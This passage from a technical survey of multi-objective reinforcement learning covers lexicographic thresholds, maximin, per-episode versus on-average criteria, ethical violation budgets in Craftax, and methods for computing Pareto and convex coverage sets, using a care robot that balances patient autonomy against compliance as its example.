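The order of the objectives matters when the thresholds conflict. Suppose the hospital requires an autonomy score of 0.4 and a compliance score of 0.75. None of the five policies meets both, so the constrained problem has no solution. If autonomy ranks first, the best policy is P4, which has the highest compliance among the policies that meet the autonomy threshold. If compliance ranks first, the best policy is P3. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer can solve a ranked problem as a series of constrained ones, adding one threshold at a time in order of importance until the agent can't meet them all. With $K$ objectives,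 the designer has to solve up to about $K$ problems.

One algorithm optimizes ranked objectives with thresholds in a single run. At each step, it computes the *gradient* of each objective, which is the change to the policy's parameters that raises that objective fastest. It follows the gradient of the most important objective still below its threshold, and adjusts that direction when it would harm a more important objective. A step at a right angle to an objective's gradient should leave that objective unchanged, but because real steps have a finite size, they can still lower it where its surface is curved. The algorithm therefore keeps the angle between its step and the gradient of each more important objective at or below 90° − Δ, where Δ is a safety margin that the designer sets. If no direction satisfies every condition, the algorithm stops.

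In a maze where avoiding penalties ranked above speed, seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of 100 test episodes. Only four of ten did so when reaching the goal ranked above avoiding penalties, the case that defeats thresholded Q-learning. In a third task, the agent had to find the right fruit on a tree with five levels of branches, where each fruit had scores for six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning failed. The new algorithm also failed without a safety margin, but succeeded with a suitable one.

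These results show that an agent can learn thresholds that Q-learning can't handle. But six of ten runs failed in a small maze, so a designer would have to check each trained policy before using it.

### Failures when outcomes are random

Random outcomes cause further problems. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a spaceship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly indirectly, which is slow but always succeeds; fly directly, which succeeds 90% of the time; or teleport, which takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The agent must take as little time as possible while keeping its chance of completing the whole trip at 88% or higher.

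| Outward leg | Return leg | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.0 | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.9 | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.61 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |

The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, but an agent that chooses its actions state by state does not find it. Once the ship has reached the far planet, a direct return succeeds with probability 0.9, which is above the 0.88 threshold, and is faster than an indirect one, so the agent chooses it. Given that return, only an indirect outward flight keeps the whole trip above the threshold. The resulting policy is Pareto-dominated because it is exactly as safe as the best plan but takes 5.4 units longer.

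To avoid the mistake, an agent that has reached the far planet would need to know how often ships fail to arrive there. Ordinary Q-learning assumes the current state contains everything relevant to the decision. Ding and colleagues tried redesigning the rewards, giving the agent statistics about all its trips, and making it commit to a plan for both legs of the journey. They conclude that all these approaches have limitations.

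They attribute much of the difficulty to noise in the estimates. With a single reward, a small error can only make the agent confuse two actions of nearly equal value. With a threshold of 0.88, an error of 0.03 can make a plan with a 0.9 chance of success look unacceptable, or one with a 0.85 chance look acceptable, and the two plans may take very different amounts of time. A care robot with a threshold on the risk of injury would have the same problem whenever a policy's true risk is close to the limit.

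*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem called *value function interference*. Its test uses a different non-linear rule, in which the score is twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes score 14 − 5 = 9. The other action always gives (8, −3, −3), which scores 16 − 9 = 7. A designer who cares about the score of each outcome should want the first action. But Q-values store averages, and the first action's average vector, (7, −3, −3), scores only 5, so the agent chooses the second.

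Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes at each of many settings. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. This can also happen in a deterministic environment if the agent reaches a state with two equally good actions and picks between them at random, because the Q-value of the action that led there becomes an average of two different vectors. Breaking ties the same way every time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

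A thresholded ranking avoids the problem when vectors tie, because the average of two tied vectors ties with both. The problem can still occur when outcomes are random, because the average outcome can reach a threshold that half of the outcomes miss.

### Protecting the lowest score

A ranking gives one objective permanent priority. *Maximin* instead gives priority to whichever objective scores lowest, by choosing the policy with the highest minimum score. For the care robot, policies P1 to P5 have minimum scores of 0, 0.12, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.5, so maximin selects P5.

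Maximin is popular for fairness, where each entry stands for a person. Suppose one option gives two patients scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Maximin treats these as equal because the lowest score is 0.4 in both, although the second option is better for one patient and worse for neither. *Leximin* corrects this by comparing the lowest scores, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. Some papers use "leximin" for a different rule, a lexicographic ordering with a fixed order of objectives.

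Maximin and leximin require all objectives to be on a common scale. If the hospital counted autonomy in doses, from 0 to 10, and left compliance between 0 and 1, the minimum scores would be 0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and maximin would select P2. A fixed ranking avoids this problem because it compares policies on one objective at a time, and a threshold can be converted to the new units along with its objective.

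Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, look for a compromise between maximin and a plain sum. They argue that a designer may not be able to specify a threshold in advance, and that a priority that fades gradually may match people's values better than one that disappears at a threshold. They also worry that an agent with dozens of objectives would usually do nothing under a strict rule, because almost any action would harm at least one objective.

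Their main proposal transforms each objective's score before adding the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The rule gives losses more weight than gains, and large losses much more. Offsetting a loss of 0.1 on one objective takes a gain of about 0.11 on another, while offsetting a loss of 2 takes a gain of about 594. Unlike a strict ranking, the rule always lets a large enough gain offset a loss, but for serious harms the required gain soon becomes impossible to achieve.

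Smith and colleagues compared several rules of this kind with thresholding on four small grid worlds that Vamplew's group had designed for *low-impact* agents, meaning agents that complete a task without unnecessary side effects. The agent receives one reward for performance and another for avoiding side effects. The worlds are as follows:

- In two of them, the agent carries bottles to a destination. It can carry two at once, but then it may drop one on the way. In one version a dropped bottle breaks, and in the other the agent can pick it up again.
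- In another, a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, while pushing it sideways takes more steps.
- In the last, the agent can walk round a corridor in 10 moves or go through two doors in 6. Leaving a door open incurs a penalty, and the desired solution is to close the doors behind it, which takes 8 moves.

One study ran each experiment nine times, once with the original rewards and eight times with either the performance or the side-effect reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. Its main proposed rule learned faster than the thresholded rule. Faster learning matters if mistakes during training cause damage, but it doesn't mean the agent behaves better after training. The experiments also used only four tiny worlds with two rewards, so they can't show how well the proposed rule works with the dozens of objectives that motivated it.

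### Small gains at the top

A strict ranking lets a trivial gain on the top objective outweigh any loss below it. Suppose the care robot had a sixth policy with an autonomy score of 0.99 and a compliance score of 0.9. With autonomy ranked first, the robot would still follow P5, giving up 0.4 of compliance, or four doses in ten, for a 0.01 gain in autonomy that no patient would notice. Anyone who accepts the continuity axiom has to reject such a ranking, because the axiom implies that a small enough gain on one objective can always be outweighed.

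The usual reply is to set a threshold. If the threshold for autonomy is 0.95, the sixth policy and P5 both qualify, and the robot follows the sixth. But the same objection applies just below the threshold. If the sixth policy scored 0.94, the robot would go back to P5 because of a shortfall of 0.01. A defender can say that the threshold marks something real, such as the point at which a patient starts to feel controlled. That answers the objection where it is true, but not where someone has just picked a round number.

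A slack lets the agent ignore small differences in a higher-ranked objective at any score level, but it also makes the agent's choice depend on policies it doesn't follow. Suppose autonomy ranks above compliance, with a slack of 0.1. Policy X scores 0.85 on autonomy and 0.9 on compliance, and policy Y scores 0.94 and 0.6. Both are within 0.1 of the best autonomy score, 0.94, so the agent follows X for its higher compliance. Now add a policy Z that scores 1.0 on autonomy and 0.1 on compliance. X is no longer within 0.1 of the best, so the agent follows Y, even though the scores of X and Y haven't changed.

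### When the order should change

Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a conflict between saving a drowning child and keeping a dinner promise. An agent that always ranks promises first would go to dinner and let the child drown. Always ranking the child's welfare first avoids this, but any fixed ranking is a problem because a promise may matter more in other situations. For example, a household robot that always put the child's welfare first would break its promise to take a neighbour to a hospital appointment if a child asked to go to the zoo.

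This objection applies more strongly to rankings than to weighted sums. In a weighted sum, the size of each reward can reflect the context. If a designer scored a child's death at −1,000, a broken promise at −10 and a missed trip to the zoo at −1, the robot would correctly break a promise to save a child but not to go to the zoo. Under a strict ranking, the size of a lower-ranked reward cannot change which objective takes priority, however serious the promise is.

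Thresholds help here too. If the child's welfare ranks above promises but counts only until the child is out of danger, the robot rescues the drowning child and otherwise keeps its promise. The designer could also split the child's welfare into two objectives, ranking the child's life above promises and the child's amusement below them.

Each of these repairs works only if someone foresaw the case. If the designer set the threshold at "unhurt" instead of "out of danger", the robot would attend to a grazed knee even if that meant breaking a promise to deliver insulin. The designer can add an entry for grazes and another for urgent promises, but the list grows with every exception, and a new entry may be ranked wrongly for a case nobody has considered.

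The remaining option is to let the order depend on the situation. Someone then has to write the rule that chooses the order, and anyone who wants to know why the robot broke a promise must examine both that rule and the ranking. A fixed order is easiest to defend when its top objectives are few and narrow, such as a ban on killing, and hardest when they are as broad as "welfare".

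## Judging each episode or the average

A hospital that sets a floor of 0.4 on the care robot's autonomy score still has to decide what must reach 0.4. It could be the average over many courses of treatment, or it could be every single course. The difference lies in the order of two operations, combining the objectives and averaging over episodes. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of totals from one episode and $u$ the combining rule. The *on-average criterion* ranks a policy by

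$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big),$$

and the *per-episode criterion* ranks it by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

Researchers call the on-average criterion scalarized expected returns (SER) and the per-episode criterion expected scalarized returns (ESR). Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, the commuter can plan for a good average, because early days make up for late ones. But if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time.

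The two criteria agree for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}].$$

The choice between them therefore matters only for other rules, such as one with a threshold or one that protects the lowest score.

### A floor on autonomy

Suppose the hospital's rule scores a course by its compliance if autonomy is at least 0.4, and gives it 0 otherwise. P4 leaves four doses to the patient in half of the courses and five in the other half, so every course has an autonomy of at least 0.4. The same is true of every course under P5, but of none under P1.

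| Policy | Average compliance, autonomy | On-average score | Courses below the floor | Per-episode score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | 0.7, 0.45 | 0.7 | 0% | 0.7 |
| P1 in 40% of courses, P5 in 60% | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| P1 in 60% of courses, P5 in 40% | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

The 40:60 mixture meets the floor comfortably on average but falls below it in 40% of courses. The on-average criterion ranks the 60:40 mixture highest, although it overrides every refusal in most courses. The per-episode criterion selects P4.

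A random mixture of policies can beat every policy in it under the on-average criterion with a non-linear rule, but never under the per-episode criterion or a weighted sum. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions and a rule that adds the logarithms of two totals, which favours balance. Totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) match the scores it reports. The per-episode criterion selects the action with (4, 4). The on-average criterion ranks a coin toss between the other two actions higher, because their average is (5, 5), although no episode ends with balanced totals.

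### Training for the per-episode criterion

Under the per-episode criterion with a non-linear rule, as in thresholded Q-learning, the worth of a future reward depends on what the agent has already collected. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, show this with a two-step problem. At the first step the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. At the second it chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the rule scores each episode by the lower of the two totals. An agent that knows its first reward picks the opposite one, ends with (4, 4) and scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only its present state picks wrongly half the time, scores 0 in those episodes and averages 2.

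An ordinary algorithm can train for the per-episode criterion if the designer makes the following changes:

1. Keep a running total of the reward vectors received so far, $\mathbf{R}_t = \mathbf{r}_1 + \dots + \mathbf{r}_t$, and reset it to zero when an episode starts.
2. Add the running total to what the agent observes, so that its policy can depend on it.
3. Replace the reward at each step with the change in the rule's score, $u(\mathbf{R}_t) - u(\mathbf{R}_{t-1})$.

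When the agent adds up these payments over an episode of $T$ steps, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(\mathbf{R}_t) - u(\mathbf{R}_{t-1})\big] = u(\mathbf{G}) - u(\mathbf{0}).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so an agent that maximises the expected sum of its scalar rewards also maximises the per-episode criterion. Suppose the care robot asks on the first four doses, the patient takes two of them, and the robot insists on the remaining six. It receives no reward for the first three doses. At the fourth, autonomy reaches 0.4, so the compliance collected so far begins to count and the robot receives 0.2. Each later dose adds 0.1, for a total of 0.8, which is the course's score under the hospital's rule.

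A designer could also give no reward until the end of the episode and then give the whole score at once. Kim and colleagues prefer to reward changes in score because the agent then learns sooner which actions helped. They also note that for a weighted sum, the change in score is the weighted reward for that step, so the agent does not need the running total.

The cancellation is exact only when every reward counts equally. With a discount factor γ, the score $u(\mathbf{R}_t)$ is added with weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ and subtracted at the next step with the smaller weight $\gamma^{t}$, which leaves a remainder of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}u(\mathbf{R}_t)$. The agent therefore benefits from a high score early in the episode even if it loses it later. With γ = 0.99, an agent that gains 10 points at the first step and loses them 100 steps later ends with a net discounted gain of 6.3, although the episode's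 final score is unchanged.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, work out when the method still works with discounting. The designer has to discount the totals too, and multiplying the totals by γ must multiply the difference between the score and $u(\mathbf{0})$ by a constant. Many rules fail this second condition, but a penalty proportional to the shortfall from a target meets it if the running total starts at minus the target.

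Tracking the rewards has a practical drawback that Vamplew and Foale say earlier researchers had overlooked. An agent with a single reward needs no rewards after training, because its policy depends only on the state. An agent that relies on a running total must keep receiving rewards for as long as it is in use, even if it has stopped learning. Engineers sometimes train robots with thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors that serve only to calculate the reward, and would normally leave these in the laboratory. If nurses rated the care robot's respect for autonomy during training, somebody would have to keep rating it on the ward.

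Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but the agent has to use its predictions from the start of training. In their two-step problem, a model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which doesn't help the agent choose, so a policy trained on real rewards would average only 2. If another route always led to totals of (3, 3), an agent without access to real rewards should take it and score 3, but it learns to do this only if it trains with the predicted rewards.

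### Four ways to train an agent in Craftax

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley tested the per-episode method on ethical behaviour in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, which was under review in August 2026. Their agents play Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources and advances through a technology tree in randomly generated worlds. The game rewards achievements and health. They added three dilemmas in which an unethical action was meant to earn more points. In No Killing, killing a harmless creature such as a cow is a violation, though the agent can grow plants for food instead. In Sustainability, each unit of wood collected beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation. In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation.

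They compared four training methods:

- The first subtracts 10 points from a single reward for each violation. Depending on the version, the episode ends at the first violation, ends at the fourth, or continues.
- The second keeps the game reward and the penalty apart and adds them with a weight on the penalty, which the group set at five values from 0.1 to 10.
- The third maximises the game reward while holding the average number of violations per episode to a limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The algorithm raises the penalty during training when the average is too high.
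- The fourth uses the per-episode criterion with a smoothed version of the thresholded rule, under which the game total counts only while the episode stays within a budget of violations.

With $R$ for the game total and $v$ for the number of violations in an episode, the per-episode rule is

$$u = \sigma\big(12(\tau - v)\big)\,R - \rho v,$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a budget of one violation, τ is 1.5 and ρ is 1. An episode with a game total of 34 then scores about 33 with one violation and about −2 with two. A strict version, with τ at 0.5 and ρ at 10, tolerates none.

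The study included 183 training runs, with three random seeds per setting and a billion game steps per run. The group then tested every agent in the same version of the game, in which a detector counted each violation but never ended an episode, and collected about 2,400 episodes per setting.

The methods were indistinguishable on mean return and mean violations. An agent with no ethical training earned 37.1 points, and every method scored 5 to 6 points less when it brought violations close to zero. The less strict settings all lay along one curve of mean return against mean violations. Singh and colleagues had expected this, because a weighted sum can already reach the best trade-offs between two averages, so no other method could improve on it.

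The difference appeared when they looked at how violations were spread across episodes. They ranked each agent's episodes by the number of violations and averaged the worst tenth. On No Killing, they compared agents with similar returns:

| Training method | Mean return | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes | Episodes with more than one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode, budget of one | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
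| Constraint, average of at most 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The per-episode agent almost always kept to its budget, and it earned about as much as the constrained agent. It earned 2.9 points less than the agent with no ethical training, while the constrained agent earned 2.7 points less. The 0.2-point gap between them is well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

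The comparison with the constraint is fairer, and the gap there is small. The weighted-sum agent had a higher return, which Singh and colleagues think makes the comparison generous to it. But on this curve a higher return goes with more violations, so the difference in return explains part of its heavier tail. Another weighted-sum agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged only 1.18 violations in its worst tenth of episodes. One with a return of 34.2 would probably average between 1.18 and 2.20.

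The group also checked whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could see its running totals. They gave a weighted-sum agent the same extra input, and at a return of 32.5 its worst tenth averaged 1.12, close to that of the ordinary weighted-sum agent. This suggests that the per-episode agent did better because of its objective rather than the extra input, although the check would be stronger if the two agents were compared at the same return. Raising the budget from one violation to two and then four brought no more points, and the worst tenth rose to 1.50 and 2.10.

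On Sustainability, at a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the constrained agent. That is a larger advantage than on No Killing. However, Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent keeps to its budget in "effectively every episode", which is true of No Killing but not of Sustainability. They also report that the agent's worst tenth of episodes on Sustainability averaged 1.14 violations. This figure and the 10% cannot describe the same pool of episodes, because if a tenth of them contained two or more violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. The figures might be averages over three runs that differed widely, and one Sustainability run did collapse.

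Proportional Force turned out not to be a dilemma. The agent with no ethical training struck from a distance only about 14 times in a million steps, so there were almost no such strikes to prevent.

Besides stating the rule as a formula, the group *distilled* it. They used the rule, with no human judgments, to label which of two episodes was better, then trained a small neural network on the labels. Under a strict ban on killing, the two versions produced nearly the same return, 30.9 for the stated rule and 31.1 for the distilled one. On Proportional Force, the distilled rule earned 35.2 points against 36.7 for the stated rule, with no gain in safety, and its results varied much more between runs. The network had learned from episodes with at most one violation each, so it had no examples of how to rank worse ones. For a game total of 40, it wrongly scored an episode with three violations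 (−21.9) above an episode with one (−26.2). On the other two dilemmas, where the episodes contained up to 11 and 26 violations, the network ranked them correctly.

These results all come from one game, with three seeds per setting. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the rewards do not quite add up to the score. The group trained matching agents without discounting to measure this error. The error lowered the score on No Killing by about 3 points without reducing compliance, and it improved the results on Sustainability.

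### Which harms can be averaged

Singh and colleagues justify the per-episode criterion by observing that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. They consider an average the right target for a power or bandwidth budget, where only the long-run total matters.

No killing can be undone, including a second one in the same episode and the one that the budget allows, so irreversibility doesn't settle whether to judge each episode or the average. Suppose two agents each kill 100 cows in 1,000 episodes. One kills a single cow in each of 100 episodes, and the other kills ten cows in each of ten. The first agent does better under a per-episode criterion with a budget of one, but someone who thinks each cow's death equally bad has no reason to prefer it.

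Judging episodes separately matters when concentrated harm is worse than the same harm spread out. This is true when each episode concerns a different person, because overriding one patient's refusals ten times is worse than overriding ten patients' refusals once each. It is also true when harm grows faster than the number of harmful acts. For example, a forest can recover from losing a few trees but not from losing many.

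For an absolute ban, it makes no difference whether we judge each episode or the average. The number of violations cannot be negative, so an average of exactly zero requires zero in every episode. The choice matters only when a rule allows some violations, as the care robot's floor does by letting the robot override up to six refusals in a course.

Averaging can also suit the person affected. A patient who stays in care for years may accept more pressure in one course if the robot gives way more in the next. The floor should then apply to that patient's care over a year, rather than to a single course or to the average over all patients. Episode boundaries are normally set for technical convenience, but under the per-episode criterion they determine how much harm the rule permits. With a budget of one overridden refusal per episode, a hospital that treats each week as an episode allows about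 four overridden refusals per patient each month, while a hospital that treats each month as an episode allows one.

Sometimes several periods matter at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of workers handling toxic substances, who can be harmed by a single large dose, by the month's total or by years of exposure. In its simulation, three workers share three tasks, and more skilled workers absorb less from the same task. The rules set limits of roughly 25 units a day and 400 a month.

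An agent that judged each day separately left the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. By the formula in the paper, this gives the most experienced worker about 17.5 units a day, which is safe for a day but adds up to an unsafe total of about 525 a month. The per-episode agent, with a month as the episode, rotated the workers so that each received about 400, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The on-average agent protected the two more experienced workers and left the excess to the third. When Mertens and colleagues multiplied the three scores together to account for all periods at once, the agent gave the least experienced worker the most toxic task even more often.

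They conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, a need that looking at a single period might have hidden. The combining rule also contributed to the result. It adds the three workers' scores, and each score barely changes once a worker is far above the limit, so exposing that worker further barely lowers the total. A rule that protected the worst-off worker would remove the incentive to keep exposing the same person.

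Kim and colleagues combine the two criteria in a single formula:

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})]\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{R}$ is the list of an episode's totals, $F$ gives the episode one or more scores, and $G$ combines the averages of those scores. The formula becomes the on-average criterion if $F$ leaves the totals unchanged, and the per-episode criterion if $G$ is a weighted sum. Suppose a robot serves three wards and an episode is one day. $F$ could score each ward on whether its treatment met the minimum standard that day, and $G$ could take the lowest of the three averages, so that good days on one ward would not make up for persistent neglect of another.

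### Limits on cost and risk

Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits the expected total of a cost, so the limit only has to hold on average across episodes. The constrained agent in Craftax could therefore satisfy its limit and still have episodes with two or three killings. To prevent this, a designer can penalise each episode's shortfall separately. Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that the expected shortfall is zero exactly when episodes meet the constraint with probability one. Minimising the expected shortfall therefore finds a policy that meets the constraint, if such a policy exists.

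Some people would go further and reject any policy with any chance of breaking the floor. No per-episode rule expresses this, because a failure in one course in a million lowers the expected score only slightly. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider an objective that gives a policy 1 if every episode is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Their planning method tracks the whole range of possible totals instead of the average, and it can optimise this objective when episodes have a fixed maximum length and there is no discounting. But the objective gives 0 both to a robot that fails once in a million courses and to one that always fails, so it can't help choose between policies when all of them have some chance of failing.

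Risk-sensitive methods change what the agent maximises. A common choice is the average over the worst share of episodes, known as *conditional value at risk* or CVaR, which is also the measure that Singh and colleagues used to compare their agents. For a single reward with total $G$ and the worst share $\alpha$, such as a tenth, it equals

$$\max_b \Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\ 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

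For any fixed $b$, the expectation is the average shortfall below $b$. This is a per-episode rule, so the agent can train with a running total as before. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), the agent starts with a budget of $b$ and subtracts each reward as it arrives. The remaining budget is the only information about the past that the agent needs. The designer then picks the starting budget that gives the highest value. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) extends the result to a wider family of risk measures.

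Singh and colleagues distinguish their method from risk-sensitive methods, which usually protect against low returns, whereas their rule limits the number of violations. The two are compatible, and they suggest adding an agent with a limit on CVaR to the comparison. They didn't train one, so nobody knows yet whether a stated budget controls the worst episodes better than a direct limit on the worst tenth of violation counts.

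## Computing a set of policies for different trade-offs

A designer who trains a single policy has to fix the weights, the threshold or the budget of violations before training. If the hospital later decides that the care robot's floor on autonomy should have been 0.25 instead of 0.4, somebody has to retrain the robot. The designer can instead compute a set of policies covering the trade-offs people might want, so that one can be picked afterwards.

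Hayes and colleagues explain when it is worth computing a set of policies. One policy is enough if the combining rule is known and will not change. A set is more useful if nobody can state the rule yet, if several parties need to see the options before they can agree, or if preferences will shift. One of their examples is a government planning its military purchases fifteen years ahead, because the next government will have other priorities. Retraining after each change would also make the agent behave poorly while it adapts. Preferences can also change much faster. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move quickly when energy is abundant and carefully when it is scarce.

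Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) point out in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* that the Pareto front does not depend on anyone's preferences. Engineers can therefore compute it before a committee agrees on a trade-off, but they have to compute it again if the list of objectives changes. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller with one objective for pollution. If its designers discover that the air is worst around a school, they have to split that objective in two and recompute the front.

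### How large the set has to be

A *coverage set* contains at least one best policy for every combining rule that somebody might adopt. If those rules are all weighted sums, the designer needs a *convex coverage set*, which has a best policy for every choice of weights. If any increasing rule is possible, the designer needs a *Pareto coverage set*, which has a policy for every value vector on the Pareto front. For the care robot, the convex coverage set contains P1 and P5, and the Pareto coverage set contains all five policies.

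The answer changes if the robot may randomize, because mixtures of P1 and P5 can then replace P2, P3 and P4 under any increasing rule applied to averages. Hayes and colleagues state the general result that a designer can build a Pareto coverage set by mixing the members of a convex coverage set. They credit this result to Vamplew and others in 2009.

| | Weighted sums only | Any increasing rule, applied to averages |
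|---|---|---|
| No randomizing | Convex coverage set | Pareto coverage set, including policies that remember the past |
| Randomizing allowed | Convex coverage set | Convex coverage set, with mixtures of its members |

This shortcut fails under the per-episode criterion, where a floor of 0.4 on autonomy selects P4, which the two-policy set leaves out.

Memory can make the Pareto coverage set much larger. Suppose an agent meets the same state ten times and each time chooses between an action worth (1, 0) and one worth (0, 1), with a discount factor of 0.9. If it sees only the state and may not randomize, it must always choose the same action, so it has two policies. If it can also count its steps, it can follow any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 action sequences. Each sequence has a different value vector, and none dominates another, because the two entries always have the same sum. The Pareto coverage set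 then has 1,024 members, while the convex coverage set still needs only two. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) warn that in endless tasks with little discounting, the number of such policies grows exponentially.

### Training again with chosen weights

The simplest way to build a set is to train an ordinary agent many times with different weights and keep the results. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried this on a standard test in which a submarine searches a grid for treasure and the two objectives are treasure and time. The grid holds ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away, and each has its own Pareto-optimal policy. Ten evenly spaced weights produced only two of these policies, one that fetched a treasure worth 1 in a single step and one that fetched a treasure worth 124 in 19 steps. The other eight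 policies are not on the convex hull, so more weights would not have helped.

*Optimistic linear support* is a method that finds the policies on the hull without repeating the same training over and over. For the care robot, with $w$ as the weight on compliance, it works as follows:

1. Train once with all the weight on compliance and once with all of it on autonomy. This gives P1 and P5.
2. Find the *corner weight*, at which the best known policies tie. P1 and P5 both score 0.667 at $w$ = 2/3.
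3. Train at that weight. If the new policy scores more than 0.667, add it to the set and work out the new corner weights. Otherwise, cross the corner off.
4. Stop when no corners are left.

No policy scores above 0.667 at the corner, so the search ends after three trainings. If the robot also had a policy with scores of (0.9, 0.4), the third training would find it, because it scores 0.733 there. The new policy ties with P1 at $w$ = 0.8 and with P5 at $w$ = 0.6, so the designer would train once more at each of those weights.

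Checking the corners is enough because each policy's score is linear in $w$, and so is the best known score between two neighbouring corners. A new policy that beats the best known score somewhere between two neighbouring corners must therefore also beat it at one of them. With two objectives, finding a set of $n$ policies takes about $2n - 1$ training runs.

The method is "optimistic" because it first visits the corner with the largest possible improvement. After the first two trainings, the designer knows only that neither score can exceed 1, so a policy that scores 1 at the corner might exist, and the possible gain there is 0.333. A designer who is short of time can ignore corners where the possible gain is small.

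In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) combined this method with neural networks. The argument about corners holds only if each training run finds the best policy for its weight, which a neural network cannot guarantee, so they use the possible gain only as a rough guide. They also save time by starting each run from the network trained at the nearest earlier weight, since similar weights usually have similar best policies. Copying everything except the last layer worked better than copying the whole network, and much better than starting from scratch. Their two tests were small. One had only two policies to find, and the other was the submarine game with its treasure values changed so that weights could select every treasure.

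Each training run has a single reward, so designers can use whatever algorithm already works for their task. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) gives this as its reason for choosing the method. Newer work looks for better ways to pick the weights. In *PA2D-MORL*, Hu and Luo (2026) derive them from a direction of change that improves all the objectives together, and train several policies in parallel to approach the Pareto front from different directions. They add that a good approximation of the front is still hard to get in complex tasks. Repeated training can also find policies off the hull if the designer gives up weighted sums. Ropke's doctoral thesis (2026) shows how to split the problem so that single-objective methods can learn the Pareto front.

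### Keeping sets of vectors: Pareto Q-learning

In place of a single Q-value for each action in each state, Van Moffaert and Nowé's *Pareto Q-learning* stores a set of value vectors, one for each worthwhile way of carrying on after that action:

$$Q_{\text{set}}(s, a) = \mathbf{R}(s, a) \oplus \gamma\, ND(s, a).$$

Here $\mathbf{R}(s, a)$ is the average immediate reward vector for the action, and $ND(s, a)$ is the set of non-dominated vectors available from the next state. The operator ⊕ adds $\mathbf{R}(s, a)$ to every vector in $ND(s, a)$.

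Their example has two steps and no discounting. In the first state, the only action is *a*, which earns (0.2, 0). In the second state, action *b* earns (0.9, 0.5), *c* earns (2.0, 0.4) and *d* earns (0, 0.6), and each ends the episode. None of these three dominates another, so the agent keeps them all. It would drop a fourth action worth (0.8, 0.5), because *b* dominates it. Adding (0.2, 0) to each gives the set for *a*: (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). A person can choose from these outcomes at the start.

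Suppose the person chooses (2.2, 0.4). The agent takes *a* and subtracts the reward it expects from that action, which leaves a target of (2.0, 0.4). It then takes *c*, the only action that meets this target. Without a target, an agent could go wrong even if it always took an undominated action. For example, one first move might earn nothing and lead to a choice between (5, 0) and (0, 2), while another earns (1, 3) and ends the episode. The first move is reasonable for someone who wants (5, 0). After it, (0, 2) is also undominated among the remaining options, but an agent that picks it does worse on both objectives than if it had taken (1, 3).

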